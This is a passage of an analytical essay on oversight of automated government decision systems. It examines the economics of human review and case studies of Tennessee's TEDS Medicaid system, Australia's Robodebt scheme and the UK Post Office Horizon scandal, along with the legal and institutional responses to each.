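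Skilled reviewers are worth their cost once the error rate passes 5%, but unskilled ones only when it passes 10%. Between those rates, two organisations with identical systems and costs will behave differently because one of them stopped checking years ago, which is a form of path dependence. This can happen even if skill falls by less than half. If the catch rate fell by a fifth, roughly the relative fall in the Polish clinics, checking at a 6% error rate would be worth about 19, just below its cost.

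The manager may not even notice that errors have risen, because checking was how she measured them. Her latest figure is still 2%.

The figure of 500 also covers only the organisation's own losses. When an agency wrongly refuses a benefit, most of the harm falls on the claimant. If a missed error costs the agency only 150, checking is worth 12 even with skilled reviewers and a 10% error rate, so the agency never starts checking. A court can raise the agency's loss by awarding compensation, and an ombudsman can raise it by publishing a critical report.

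An organisation can escape the trap by retraining its reviewers. With 10,000 cases a year and a 6% error rate, restoring their skill would gain it 40,000 a year, before the cost of the training. It could also avoid the trap by never stopping reviews completely. Checking a random 5% of cases while the error rate is 2% would cost 10,000 a year and save 4,000 by catching errors. For a net cost of 6,000 a year, the manager would know the current error rate and keep some reviewers in practice, although 500 cases a year might not be enough to keep them catching 80% of errors. Bainbridge similarly suggested that operators in industrial plants could run the process by hand for a short part of each shift, or practise on a simulator.

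### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, 1997) offers another explanation of why the person in charge stops checking. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision, which belongs to whoever has the information. A boss who knows little about the options will usually accept a well-informed subordinate's recommendation, because choosing blindly would be worse.

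In a simplified version of their model, the boss finds out which option is best with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. If the boss knows, she picks the option that is worth B to her. If only the subordinate knows, she accepts his choice, which is worth B to her with probability α and nothing otherwise. If neither knows, they do nothing. Before she counts the cost of finding out, her expected gain is

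EB + (1 − E)eαB

so each increase in E is worth (1 − αe)B times the size of the increase. The better informed the subordinate is, and the more closely his interests match hers, the less she gains by finding out for herself. If e and α are both 0.5, the multiplier is 0.75B. If both are 0.9, it is 0.19B. She keeps the right to overrule him but has little reason to learn enough to use it.

An accurate automated system can take the subordinate's place. The official who signs the decision has formal authority but little reason to study the file, so the system's output settles most cases. Aghion and Tirole did not consider such deference a failure, partly because a subordinate who is rarely overruled has more reason to look for good options. An agency does not get this benefit from software, whose output does not depend on motivation. The model also assumes that the boss knows how far she can trust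 the recommendation, but an official who has stopped checking may not know that the figure she relies on is years out of date.

### Tennessee's Medicaid system

TennCare, Tennessee's version of Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people with low incomes or disabilities, covers about 1.7 million people. In 2012 the state began procuring a new system to decide who was eligible, which the consulting firm Deloitte designed and built. The Tennessee Eligibility Determination System (TEDS) went live in 2019. Unlike the two older systems, TEDS could apply the eligibility rules and approve or end a person's coverage without human involvement.

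TennCare soon needed its automated system. Hagan (2020), the official in charge of eligibility, said in a court declaration that each month TennCare normally handled 100,000 annual renewals and 200,000 other eligibility checks, plus 400,000 applications a year. She had 724 staff for this work, 228 of whom dealt with appeals. Without the system, the other 496 would each have had to process about 600 renewals and checks a month by hand, in addition to the applications.

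People who had lost their coverage brought a class action, *A.M.C. v. Smith*. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) gives Judge Waverly Crenshaw's findings after a five-day trial. At launch, TEDS did not reliably load data identifying people who qualified through Supplemental Security Income, a federal benefit for poor people who are old or disabled. Staff could find some of the missing information elsewhere in the system, but did so inconsistently. TennCare did not properly load the data for two of the affected categories until April 2023.

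When TennCare moved DiJuana Davis's records into TEDS, it merged her family with another that had the same case number and then sent its letters to the wrong address. Davis did not answer them, so TEDS ended coverage for her and her five children, and she could not have an operation that TennCare had already approved. TennCare had no way of knowing which other families it had mixed up, and it relied on them to appeal or reapply.

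People who reapplied could be refused again because of the same error. Carlissa Caudill, who had severe lung disease, received Supplemental Security Income and was therefore entitled to coverage, but TennCare told her that she belonged to no eligible group. She appealed, and TennCare closed the appeal when she did not reply to a letter asking what mistake it had made. A call-centre worker suggested that she reapply. She did so twice, and TennCare refused her both times for the same false reason. Lawyers at the Tennessee Justice Center wrote to TennCare, telling it to look at her benefit, and it restored her coverage within three weeks. In the similar case of Johnny Walker, TennCare found its error the day after the lawyers wrote.

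### How TennCare screened appeals

TennCare relied on its own records when it decided who would get a hearing. The judge made no findings about the evidence used at the hearings themselves. A lawyer in TennCare's Legal Review Unit read each appeal alongside the documents and notes in TEDS and assessed whether it raised a "valid factual dispute", meaning one that would change the outcome if the person was right. If the lawyer saw none, TennCare asked for more information and closed the appeal if the answer did not satisfy it. The lawyer had formal authority to send a case to a hearing, but much of what the lawyer knew about the case came from TEDS, the system whose decision the person was disputing.

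Late appeals raised a similar problem. People who missed the deadline often said they had never received the letter ending their coverage. TennCare accepted this only if its own records supported it, for example by showing returned mail, or if the person could offer some further explanation. It never held a hearing on the question. Someone whose address was wrong in TEDS might therefore have had to rely on records in TEDS to prove the error. TennCare's reviewers did sometimes find such errors, as they did with Davis's address about seven weeks after her coverage had ended.

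Between March 2019 and October 2022, TennCare received 88,604 timely appeals against ending or changing coverage. It resolved 74,629 of them (84%) in the person's favour without a hearing, held hearings in 6,706 and recorded 1,502 as withdrawn. The remaining 5,767 people got neither a hearing nor a decision in their favour. The judge thought it sensible to skip hearings that people no longer needed, and internal review helped most people who appealed on time. Like the British tribunal figures, the 84% is not an error rate for all decisions, and some people may have won by sending in a missing document. But TennCare corrected thousands of individual cases while leaving known defects in the system for months or years, and fixing those defects sooner would have spared people the need to appeal.

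### What the court decided

The state argued that TEDS was designed to consider every category of eligibility, and that its mistakes came from bad data, staff errors or other defects. Judge Crenshaw rejected the distinction and wrote that TennCare "cannot divorce itself from TEDS or its workers". In August 2024 he held that TennCare had violated the Americans with Disabilities Act by failing to consider disability-related categories. He also held that the way TennCare applied its policy for screening appeals broke Medicaid law and the constitutional guarantee of due process, because it denied people hearings they were entitled to. When people said they had appealed late because a letter never arrived, due process required TennCare to accept that reason or at least hold a hearing on it.

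The plaintiffs failed to prove some of their claims, including that TennCare gave disabled people too little in-person help. The judge also acknowledged that TEDS worked as intended for hundreds of thousands of people.

The ruling did not bring a quick remedy. Under the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee's *Agreed Order Granting Motion to Alter or Amend the Judgment* (2024), issued that September, the ruling is not yet final and cannot yet be appealed. The court ordered the two sides to mediate. In November 2025 the Tennessee Justice Center, which represents the plaintiffs, still said on its website that the judge would hold a hearing on remedies if mediation failed.

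### Dependence on the supplier

Deloitte still maintains and regularly updates TEDS. Hagan has the final say over changes, so the state has formal authority. But TennCare's eligibility rules now exist as code, and the same system assembles TennCare's letters from a series of if-then statements. Even a correction to a letter has to be prioritised against other software changes.

TennCare put off one such correction for more than three years. Federal rules required it to cite the specific regulation behind each decision to end coverage, but its letters to more than 179,000 people cited a 95-page collection of rules instead. Hagan testified that TennCare had considered other system changes more urgent. The judge did not find that Deloitte had caused the delay or controlled any of the agency's decisions.

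Replacing Deloitte would be slow and risky for the state. TEDS took seven years from the start of procurement to launch. A new supplier would have to recode the rules for more than 40 eligibility categories and move the records of 1.7 million people, and TennCare misfiled Davis's family during the last such move. A supplier in Deloitte's position can take into account how hard it would be to replace when it negotiates a renewal, even if it has behaved perfectly well.

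TennCare reduced its reliance on TEDS without replacing it. In 2020 it began asking the federal Social Security Administration to confirm that a person had stopped receiving Supplemental Security Income before ending their coverage on that basis. In September 2023 it added a question about past receipt of the benefit to its forms. Both changes gave TennCare evidence from outside the system, but the first came more than a year after TEDS launched and the second more than four years after.

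### Systems that learn from their own decisions

TEDS follows rules that people wrote, so a defect stays the same until someone fixes it. A system that learns from past decisions can make its own errors harder to find.

A lender's model might refuse everyone with an irregular income, say 200 of its 1,000 applicants. If 170 of them (85%) would have repaid, and lending is profitable whenever more than 80% of borrowers repay, the lender should have accepted all 200. It never finds this out, because it sees repayments only from the 800 people it accepted. If it trains next year's model on those 800, the data will contain no evidence that the refusals were wrong, because they include nobody with an irregular income.

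The lender wants to know P(repays | features), the chance that an applicant with certain recorded features will repay. From its data, it can estimate only P(repays | features, accepted). The two can differ if loan officers accepted people for reasons they did not record, and if the lender accepted nobody with those features, it cannot estimate even the second probability. Similarly, Green and Chen's test of risk scores covered only released defendants, so it could not show how the algorithm would perform on people whom judges had kept in jail.

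A benefits agency can make the problem worse by training a model on its past decisions as if they were correct. A wrongful refusal then becomes an example for the model to copy. If a reviewer approved that refusal out of automation bias, the approval makes the example look more trustworthy, though it added no evidence. The agency may then test the new model against the same records and conclude that it is highly accurate.

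Successful appeals can correct some of these records, if someone changes the label in the training data, but only for people who appealed. A lender can learn more by accepting a random share of the applicants its model would refuse. Accepting one in twenty would give the lender in the example ten such loans a year, far too few to distinguish an 85% repayment rate from 80%. A lender a hundred times larger would have a thousand, enough to estimate the rate to within about two percentage points. Courts can hardly release defendants at random to test a risk score, so researchers compare strict judges with lenient ones, who release some of the people a strict judge would have detained.

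## Robodebt: an Australian agency that lost in the tribunal and carried on

Australia's Department of Human Services (DHS), which ran the Centrelink benefit offices, chose the method that caused its mistakes, whereas TennCare's mistakes came mostly from bad data and software defects. DHS kept using the method for more than two and a half years after a tribunal ruled that the method's results did not prove anyone owed money.

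Under the scheme Australians call Robodebt, the Department of Human Services (DHS) demanded repayments between 2015 and 2019 from people who had supposedly hidden wages while on benefits, going back to the 2010–11 tax year. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, counts 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people. Terry Carney, an emeritus professor of law, is not a detached observer, because he sat on the tribunal and wrote one of the main rulings against DHS. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry under Catherine Holmes, agreed with him about the law. It called the scheme "neither fair nor legal", according to a summary of its findings that the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet released under freedom of information law.

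### Income averaging

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office gave DHS wage figures for whole years. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how DHS divided a person's annual wages by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight of the year. If that was more than the person had reported for a fortnight on benefit, DHS inferred that they had under-reported their wages.

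Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year, then loses her job. She spends the second half on a benefit of $500 a fortnight and truthfully reports no earnings. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above $100 a fortnight.

averaged income = (13 × $2,000) / 26 = $1,000 a fortnight

| Illustrative amounts per fortnight | First half: working | Second half: on benefit |
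|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged earnings | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | None claimed | $50 |
| Apparent overpayment | $0 | $450 |

Over 13 fortnights she appears to owe $5,850, when she owes nothing. Averaging also understates her earnings in the first half of the year, but this doesn't offset the false debt because she was not claiming then.

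Averaging gives the right answer for someone with steady wages, but many people on benefits have irregular earnings. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, pointed out in Austaxpolicy that students are especially likely to be misjudged, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. Before Robodebt, officials used averaging fairly rarely, usually with the recipient's agreement and alongside other information about their income. The Commission thought averaging legitimate if other evidence showed that the average matched what the person had earned.

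DHS had evidence of the problem before the scheme started. In 2014 it compared debts calculated by averaging with debts that staff had worked out by hand, and just over 95% of them differed. The Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for the legislation, also received legal advice that year that such debts might not be consistent with the law. DHS officials then removed the references to averaging from the proposal. The version that went to a cabinet committee in March 2015 stated that DHS would not change how it assessed income.

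### Automation and the burden of proof

For years before Robodebt, DHS compared its records with tax data, and officials investigated any discrepancy before raising a debt. They raised about 20,000 debts a year. Carney describes Robodebt as little more than the same process without the human investigation. After DHS removed that step, new debts reached 20,000 a week.

DHS left recipients to establish what they had earned each fortnight. It sent them a letter about the discrepancy and asked them to show that they had not under-reported their income. If they could not, it demanded repayment. DHS had legal powers to obtain salary records, but a former casual worker might have to track down payslips from an employer she had left five years earlier.

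DHS officials defended averaging as a last resort for cases without better information, but they used it in between 52% and 66% of debts in the three financial years from July 2017. The discrepancy was also weak evidence of an overpayment. In one later version of the scheme, about 48% of the people who received a first letter turned out to have no debt.

### How a disputed debt went through review

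A recipient who disputed a debt had to go through two internal reviews before she could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal.

| Step | Evidence | Could the reviewer question averaging? |
|---|---|---|
| Reassessment by the original decision-maker | Tax data and any payslips the recipient could find | Not in practice, because DHS treated averaging as lawful |
| Internal review by an authorised review officer | Much the same file | The officer could change the debt, but worked in a department that accepted averaging |
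| First tier of the tribunal | The file and whatever the recipient added at the hearing; the member could direct DHS to obtain salary records | Yes, in a fresh review |

DHS had added the first step, which the law did not require, and Carney thinks it discouraged people from going further. Neither internal reviewer had much reason to doubt the method. The Royal Commission found that the belief in averaging as a long-standing, lawful practice was so entrenched that even the department's lawyers could not question it in the way their profession required. A recipient with complete payslips might still get her debt corrected, but without them the reviewers started from the same averaged figure, with the same confidence in it, and were likely to repeat the first decision's errors.

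DHS also sometimes delayed or refused to make the final decision people needed before they could appeal. Nobody knows how many people gave up during internal review, because DHS did not mark Robodebt cases in its records. Even to count the tribunal cases for the inquiry, staff had to search debt files by hand for suspicious runs of identical fortnightly earnings.

Tribunal members, by contrast, decided each case afresh and could consider whether averaging proved an overpayment. On 8 March 2017, Carney ruled that averaged tax data was insufficient evidence of an overpayment and could not create a debt in law. He set the debt aside and directed DHS to use its legal powers to obtain fortnightly salary records and recalculate the debt from them.

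Roughly 400 Robodebt debts reached the tribunal, about one in 2,000. Carney counts around 210 first-tier rulings against the scheme, so DHS lost a little over half of the cases. In the rest, members did not necessarily accept averaging, since they could decide a case on other grounds, but some evidently did.

### Why the rulings changed nothing

The tribunal's first tier heard these cases in private and did not publish its reasons. Its members were not bound by one another's decisions. If DHS had appealed to the second tier, the hearing and the ruling would have been public. DSS began one appeal, against a decision of May 2018, but dropped it. The second tier never ruled on any of the roughly 210 adverse decisions.

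Elizabeth Bundy managed the DHS appeals branch. According to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023), she told the inquiry that she had never read the March 2017 ruling, and that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. A DHS lawyer had already reviewed this one and found no error of law and no grounds for appeal, but DHS had no system for bringing such a conclusion to senior officials. The New Daily's *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (2023) reports that, according to Bundy, staff thought they could rely on tax data when they could not contact an employer. She said that in hindsight this was "a flawed assumption".

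The department gave two main reasons for carrying on without appealing. One was that tribunal members disagreed about averaging, so it felt free to reject the rulings against it. That disagreement was a better reason to appeal, because a second-tier ruling could have resolved it. The other was concern for recipients, who would have had to go through a second hearing. That concern would be reasonable in an ordinary case, but the Royal Commission was sceptical. The internal advice on the May 2018 decision had hardly considered the recipient's welfare, but had noted that an appeal would make the question of legality public and undermine the whole approach.

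Accepting the tribunal's decisions without appealing also cost the agency little. The government eventually had to repay or write off $1.751 billion, or about $2,200 per debt. At that average, giving up the debts in all 210 cases would have cost about $460,000, while losing a single public appeal could have put the whole $1.751 billion at risk. An agency sure of its legal position might still have appealed, because a win would have ended the adverse rulings.

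DHS also did not tell the other members of the tribunal about the adverse rulings. The Royal Commission found that this broke the department's duty as a model litigant, the standard of fairness that the Australian government must meet in legal proceedings. A member who accepted averaging in 2018 might not have known that colleagues had rejected it, or that the department's own lawyers had seen no grounds for appeal.

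The tribunal could be independent in every case it heard and still have almost no effect on the scheme. If N decisions are wrong, a share a of them reaches the tribunal and the tribunal corrects a share c of those, then

errors corrected = N × a × c

One in 2,000 of the 794,000 debts reached the tribunal, and slightly more than half of those challenges succeeded, or about 210. If every member had ruled against averaging every time, about 400 would have succeeded, or 0.05% of the debts. A more independent tribunal could therefore have achieved very little by itself. To correct the whole system, somebody had to apply the rulings to everyone else with an averaged debt, and the tribunal left that to DHS.

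### The Ombudsman and the Federal Court

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who could investigate the scheme as a whole, did so in early 2017 and concluded that April that it was operating consistently with the law. He depended on officials for much of his evidence, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at DSS, intentionally misled his office. In 2019 the Ombudsman drafted another report that discussed the scheme's legality. He removed that discussion after the head of DHS told him the legal position was "not uncertain", a statement the Royal Commission found misleading.

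The scheme ended only after recipients challenged it in court. In February 2019 Madeleine Masterton, a recipient, asked the Federal Court to review her debt, and DHS recalculated it five days after she filed. In March, government lawyers wrote in draft advice that she had good prospects. The Royal Commission found that DHS then tried to prevent the court from ruling on averaging. DHS made similar efforts when Deanna Amato brought a second case in June.

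DHS also took five months to send the question to the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser. He advised in September 2019 that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law, but the responsible minister did not learn of this for another five weeks. On 19 November the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely from averaged income. Eight days later the Federal Court declared Amato's debt unlawful, with the government's consent. Her case brought about a change that 210 tribunal rulings had not, partly because the judgment was public and the government's lawyers had told it that it had no arguable defence.

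Recipients also brought a class action, which they settled in 2020. LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, put the compensation at almost $112 million, on top of refunds. A further settlement of $475 million followed in 2025, and the Federal Court approved it in June 2026. Carney puts the total at $2.4 billion, including repayments, cancelled debts, settlements, and legal and other costs.

The government originally budgeted for savings of $4.772 billion. The Royal Commission estimated that the scheme saved $406 million and cost $971 million to run and wind up, a net loss of $565 million before the later settlement. Two mothers gave evidence about sons who had died by suicide after being caught up in the scheme, and the Commission was confident that there had been other such deaths.

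### Changes since the inquiry

In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission reported on six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. It found that two of them, Wilson and Mark Withnell, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell, a senior DHS official, had intentionally misled DSS officers while they were preparing the cabinet proposal in 2015. The commission cleared the other four of corrupt conduct, including Scott Morrison, the social services minister at the time and later prime minister. It did not refer anyone for prosecution because there was too little evidence admissible in a criminal court.

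Parliament replaced the tribunal with the Administrative Review Tribunal, which opened in October 2024. The new tribunal can publish anonymised reasons in important cases and send significant questions to a senior panel, whose rulings other members, apart from judges, must take into account. Its president must also tell ministers and agencies about systemic problems. An agency notified of a problem in this way has three months to tell the Administrative Review Council what it has done about it. The government revived the council, an oversight body, on the inquiry's recommendation.

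These powers address the right problem, but they only work if the tribunal uses them. Second-tier social security hearings are now private too, so the public relies on what the tribunal chooses to publish. The tribunal had finished 4,358 social security cases by the end of June 2025 and had published 104 social security decisions by the end of July. That may be enough if the 104 include the important decisions.

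The first test went fairly well. In 2024 a senior panel of the old tribunal ruled on another Centrelink error, which had put people's earnings in the wrong fortnights. The department suspended recovery of the affected debts reasonably quickly. In December the new tribunal's president made the problem his first systemic referral, but the Administrative Review Council declined to hold an inquiry. The High Court later disagreed with the panel about the law, and Parliament resolved the matter with retrospective legislation and a compensation scheme. Even so, the department had treated one ruling as relevant to thousands of other cases, which DHS had refused to do under Robodebt.

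The tribunal did not detect a separate fault in the employment department's software. In 2022 Parliament made cancelling certain unemployment payments discretionary, but the software went on cancelling them automatically. Carney reports that the department took ten months to pause the cancellations after recognising the problem.

Australia still has no general law on automated decisions by government. The Royal Commission recommended one, along with a body to audit such systems, and the government accepted both recommendations. The Australian Government's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024) listed them as "ongoing". In July 2026 ministers promised a framework for federal agencies, but gave little detail. A narrower change to privacy law, which takes effect on 10 December 2026, will require organisations to disclose in their privacy policies when they use software to make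 decisions that significantly affect people, but not to explain how the software works.

### Carney's case for a regulator

Carney thinks the new tribunal protects individuals better but is too slow to stop another Robodebt. An agency raising 20,000 debts a week could raise 260,000 more in the three months it has to respond to a referral. Robodebt ended on a point of law, so judges might have no reason to stop a future scheme that was lawful but badly inaccurate. Individual appeals against such a scheme would again reach only a tiny share of the errors.

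He therefore wants a regulator that can monitor automated systems and enforce standards without waiting for complaints. Agencies would have to tell people when they use automation and give them access to the code on request. If a supplier refused access, the government should build its own system, even if that costs more. He also opposes rules that apply stricter safeguards only to "high-risk" decisions. A mistake of a few dollars in one fortnight looks minor, but Centrelink repeated the earnings error for years across at least 100,000 calculations, and it added up to large sums.

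Carney emphasises how few people appealed. That explains why the tribunal helped so few people, but not why the scheme lasted so long. DHS had a clear ruling against averaging in March 2017, and its own lawyer could find no error in the ruling. Ten times as many appeals might have led to 2,000 more corrected debts and the same response from the department. The regulator Carney proposes would help mainly because it could order an agency to stop.

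Power alone might not be enough, though, because the Ombudsman already had strong powers to obtain information and, as Carney notes, did not use them. A regulator that relied on an agency's account of its own legal position could be misled in the same way. It would do better to recalculate a random sample of debts from payslips. DHS had made a comparison of this kind in 2014. If the error rate was anywhere near 95%, about twenty files would have been enough to show that something was badly wrong.

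## The Post Office and Horizon: an organisation reviewing its own software

Horizon, the software that showed money missing from Britain's local post offices, also kept their accounts. The people who ran them therefore had no separate record to disprove a shortfall, unlike a Centrelink recipient who had kept all her payslips and could use them to show that her Robodebt debt was false.

Most of them were subpostmasters, self-employed people who ran a branch under contract to the state-owned Post Office. From 1999 the Post Office had them use Horizon, an accounting system from the technology company Fujitsu. Horizon recorded every sale and payment and worked out how much cash the branch should have.

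shortfall = cash Horizon calculated − cash the subpostmaster counted

A shortfall could result from theft, a mistake at the counter or an error in Horizon's calculation. In 2015 a worker at the Dalmellington branch in Scotland recorded the arrival of £8,000 in cash and pressed the key several times because the screen had not cleared. Horizon recorded the £8,000 four times, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short.

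Horizon only kept accounts. People at the Post Office decided whether to demand money, end a contract or prosecute, but they treated the shortfalls it reported as debts and often as evidence of theft.

### From a shortfall to a conviction

| Step | Who could have tested Horizon | What they relied on |
|---|---|---|
| A shortfall appears at the end of an accounting period | The subpostmaster could recount the cash, but could not see Fujitsu's records of faults | Horizon's printouts and a telephone helpline |
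| The Post Office demands payment | Its accounting department could ask Fujitsu to look for a fault | Horizon's balance and the subpostmaster's contract |
| Security staff investigate | Investigators could order detailed transaction logs from Fujitsu | The shortfall, a count of the cash and an interview |
| Post Office lawyers prosecute | The lawyers could ask for tests and fault records | The investigators' file and statements from Fujitsu staff |
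| A court tries the case | The defence could hire an expert, and the judge could order the Post Office to hand over records | Fujitsu's witnesses and the presumption that the computer was working |

Before a trial, only the Post Office could ask Fujitsu for the records that could settle whether Horizon was at fault, and it had little wish to. According to Computer Weekly's *Post Office investigators saw subpostmasters as ‘enemies’*, a 2013 report for the Post Office's head lawyer found that investigators focused on recovering money and did not look into claims that Horizon was to blame.

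Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop and post office in Hampshire, rang the helpline about a shortfall of about £2,000, and it doubled as she followed the instructions. She had to sign off the accounts to keep trading, so she signed balances she knew were wrong. An investigator found no evidence that she had stolen anything. The Post Office charged her with theft anyway, then dropped that charge when she pleaded guilty to false accounting and agreed to repay £36,000 and not to blame Horizon. Anyone who saw only the court record could take her plea as confirmation that Horizon had been right.

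The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) cites reports of more than 900 convictions of subpostmasters between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years. The yearly average rose from about eight to more than fifty. Managers could think that Horizon was exposing thefts that paper accounts had hidden, but a faulty system would have produced the same rise. To find out which it was, somebody had to look for the stolen money or examine the software. In Hamilton's case, the Post Office looked for evidence of theft, found none and prosecuted her anyway.

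The Post Office brought most of these cases itself, as a private prosecutor, so no outside lawyer had to approve them. But an outside prosecutor adds little protection when it works from the same accounts, and outside prosecutors made the same mistake. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reports that the Department for Work and Pensions prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters with the Post Office's support.

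### The presumption that the computer was working

English criminal courts once required anyone relying on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. The UK Government's call for evidence, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), explains that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing this rule in 1997, and that since 2000 courts have presumed that a computer was working unless there is evidence to the contrary. If the defendant produces such evidence, the prosecution must prove that the computer was reliable.

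The defendant therefore has to take the first step, and subpostmasters could rarely do so. They were not software experts or forensic accountants, as Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* points out, and Fujitsu held the evidence they needed. Seema Misra, a subpostmaster in Surrey, stood trial in October 2010 over a shortfall of about £74,000. Her lawyers hired an expert and repeatedly asked for more data, but the expert could only suggest faults that might have affected her branch. Shortly before the trial, Post Office and Fujitsu staff had discussed a bug that gave dozens of branches wrong balances. A note of their meeting warned that the bug could affect court cases in which branches disputed Horizon's figures, but nobody told Misra's lawyers. The jury convicted her, and she was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

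How much the presumption contributed to the convictions is less clear than campaigners sometimes suggest. The journalist Nick Wallis, in Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, knew of no subpostmaster's case in which anyone had quoted it, though he reported the view that it effectively reversed the burden of proof. Fujitsu staff also kept signing statements that the system had been operating properly, in much the same words as the repealed law. Under the old rule, the supplier might therefore have certified the system and the verdict might have been the same. An obligation to hand over the fault records would have helped Misra more. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, it blamed the Post Office, as prosecutor, for treating a shortfall as a certain loss and leaving the accused to prove otherwise.

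The argument for keeping the presumption is practical. In a written answer, *Admissibility of Evidence* (2022), justice minister Cartlidge defended it as widely used and open to rebuttal. Prosecutors rely on computer evidence in many driving cases, and Gazette.ie's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules* reports the justice ministry's concern that having to prove every device was working could slow trials. The Law Commission had also thought that most computer errors were either obvious or caused by data-entry mistakes, but Horizon's bugs were often neither.

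A proposal in the House of Lords largely met the practical objection. According to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), courts would admit computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge, and would admit other computer evidence only if satisfied that it was reliable. Most driving cases would go on as before. Lord Arbuthnot, who has campaigned for subpostmasters for years, said that France, Germany and India all had stricter rules and that their criminal courts still functioned. The proposal left the details to court rules, and Baroness Kidron asked how a defendant could challenge the evidence without proper access to the system.

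The call for evidence closed in April 2025 and has not led to a change in the law. According to Parallel Parliament, the opposition was still asking almost a year later what had come of it. Lord Beamish suspected that ministers had found the subject "too hard to deal with". The minister preferred to change the rules of criminal procedure, so the proposal's sponsor withdrew it in March 2026. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026) made the next amendments to those rules but did not change the parts on hearsay and expert evidence.

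### The Ismay report

Two months before Misra's trial, the Post Office reviewed Horizon internally and found nothing wrong. Managers had considered a proper investigation early in 2010, as complaints grew. According to Computer Weekly, Rob Wilson, the lawyer responsible for prosecutions, agreed that an investigation was imperative if there were doubts about Horizon's integrity, then gave a long list of reasons not to hold one.

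That August the managing director instead received a report by Rod Ismay, *Horizon — Response to Challenges Regarding Systems Integrity* (Ismay, 2010), which concluded that Horizon was robust. Ismay was head of product and branch accounting, the department that pursued subpostmasters for the shortfalls. He later told the public inquiry that management had asked him for reasons to be confident in the system. The inquiry also heard the report described as "one side of the coin" (Payne, 2023). Ismay denied that it was a whitewash but accepted that it could look imbalanced.

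Ismay's evidence, like his instructions, was one-sided. Computer Weekly's *Post Office executive produced one sided report* says he used information from Gareth Jenkins, a senior Fujitsu engineer who also testified for the prosecution at Misra's trial. Ismay treated the Post Office's court victories as evidence for Horizon, although those courts had relied on Horizon. He also wrote that the system had no "backdoors", but Fujitsu's support staff could change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing.

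Ismay also advised against commissioning an independent review, for reasons that would apply whether or not Horizon worked. He warned that the Post Office would have to disclose any such review in court. He also warned that if people thought the Post Office doubted its own system, it would have to halt all its prosecutions and might face questions from the Court of Appeal about the people it had already sent to prison.

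Ismay's readers could have ordered a review, but some had their own reasons not to. He sent copies of his report to the heads of security and criminal law, whose staff had investigated and prosecuted subpostmasters. The managing director, Dave Smith, later told Post Office Scandal, for its piece *The Ismay Report*, that he did not remember Ismay's report. Others evidently found it useful, since the company secretary forwarded it to senior colleagues in March 2012 in an email headed *Horizon Integrity* (2012).

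### Second Sight and the mediation scheme

A few months after that email, under pressure from MPs led by Arbuthnot, the Post Office hired Second Sight, a small firm of forensic accountants. Unlike Ismay, Second Sight took evidence from subpostmasters and compared their accounts of particular losses with the Post Office's records.

Second Sight's interim report of July 2013 said that it had so far found no evidence of system-wide problems with Horizon. It also described two bugs that had affected 76 branches, and criticised the way the Post Office supported and investigated subpostmasters. In public, the Post Office emphasised the lack of evidence of system-wide problems. The review had covered only a handful of cases, so its failure to find a general fault was weak evidence that none existed. The two bugs also showed that Horizon's figures could not be trusted without checking.

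That month Simon Clarke, a barrister at Cartwright King, one of the Post Office's law firms, advised that Jenkins had known of bugs and had not disclosed them when he gave evidence. Clarke thought the Post Office should not use him as a witness again. Cartwright King then reviewed past prosecutions, including some it had handled itself, to see whether defendants should have received more information. The review went back only to 2010, when a new version of Horizon came in. Convicted subpostmasters did not learn of Clarke's advice about Jenkins until 2020.

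In August 2013 the Post Office opened a mediation scheme, which attracted 150 applications. It investigated each complaint itself, Second Sight reviewed the investigation, and a working group under a retired appeal judge considered whether the case was suitable for mediation. The scheme examined applicants' cases more closely than the helpline staff or debt collectors had. But a mediator cannot impose a settlement, and the Post Office resisted mediating with people who had criminal convictions. It argued, correctly, that only a court could overturn a conviction, but it could still have discussed how the shortfall arose and given the applicant any evidence that would support an appeal.

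One of Second Sight's directors told a parliamentary committee in February 2015 that the Post Office had refused to hand over its full prosecution files. The firm could not compel disclosure, and the Post Office both paid it and controlled its contract. In March the Post Office dismissed Second Sight and closed the working group. Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* reports that the Post Office's head lawyer sent the magazine a threatening letter in the same period. Second Sight's last report, in April, described Horizon as systemically flawed for some users in some circumstances, but the firm no longer had a role in deciding what happened to them.

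Second Sight came much closer to independence than Ismay had. It gathered fresh evidence and criticised its client, and the bugs it reported prompted legal advice that eventually helped to overturn convictions. That took years because the Post Office decided who saw the advice.

### The High Court judgment

Alan Bates, a former subpostmaster, and more than 500 others sued the Post Office with money from a litigation funder, which allowed them to obtain and examine evidence that Misra could not. The court ordered the Post Office to produce records, and both sides' experts studied thousands of Fujitsu's fault reports. The Post Office had at first disputed the relevance of Fujitsu's log of known errors.

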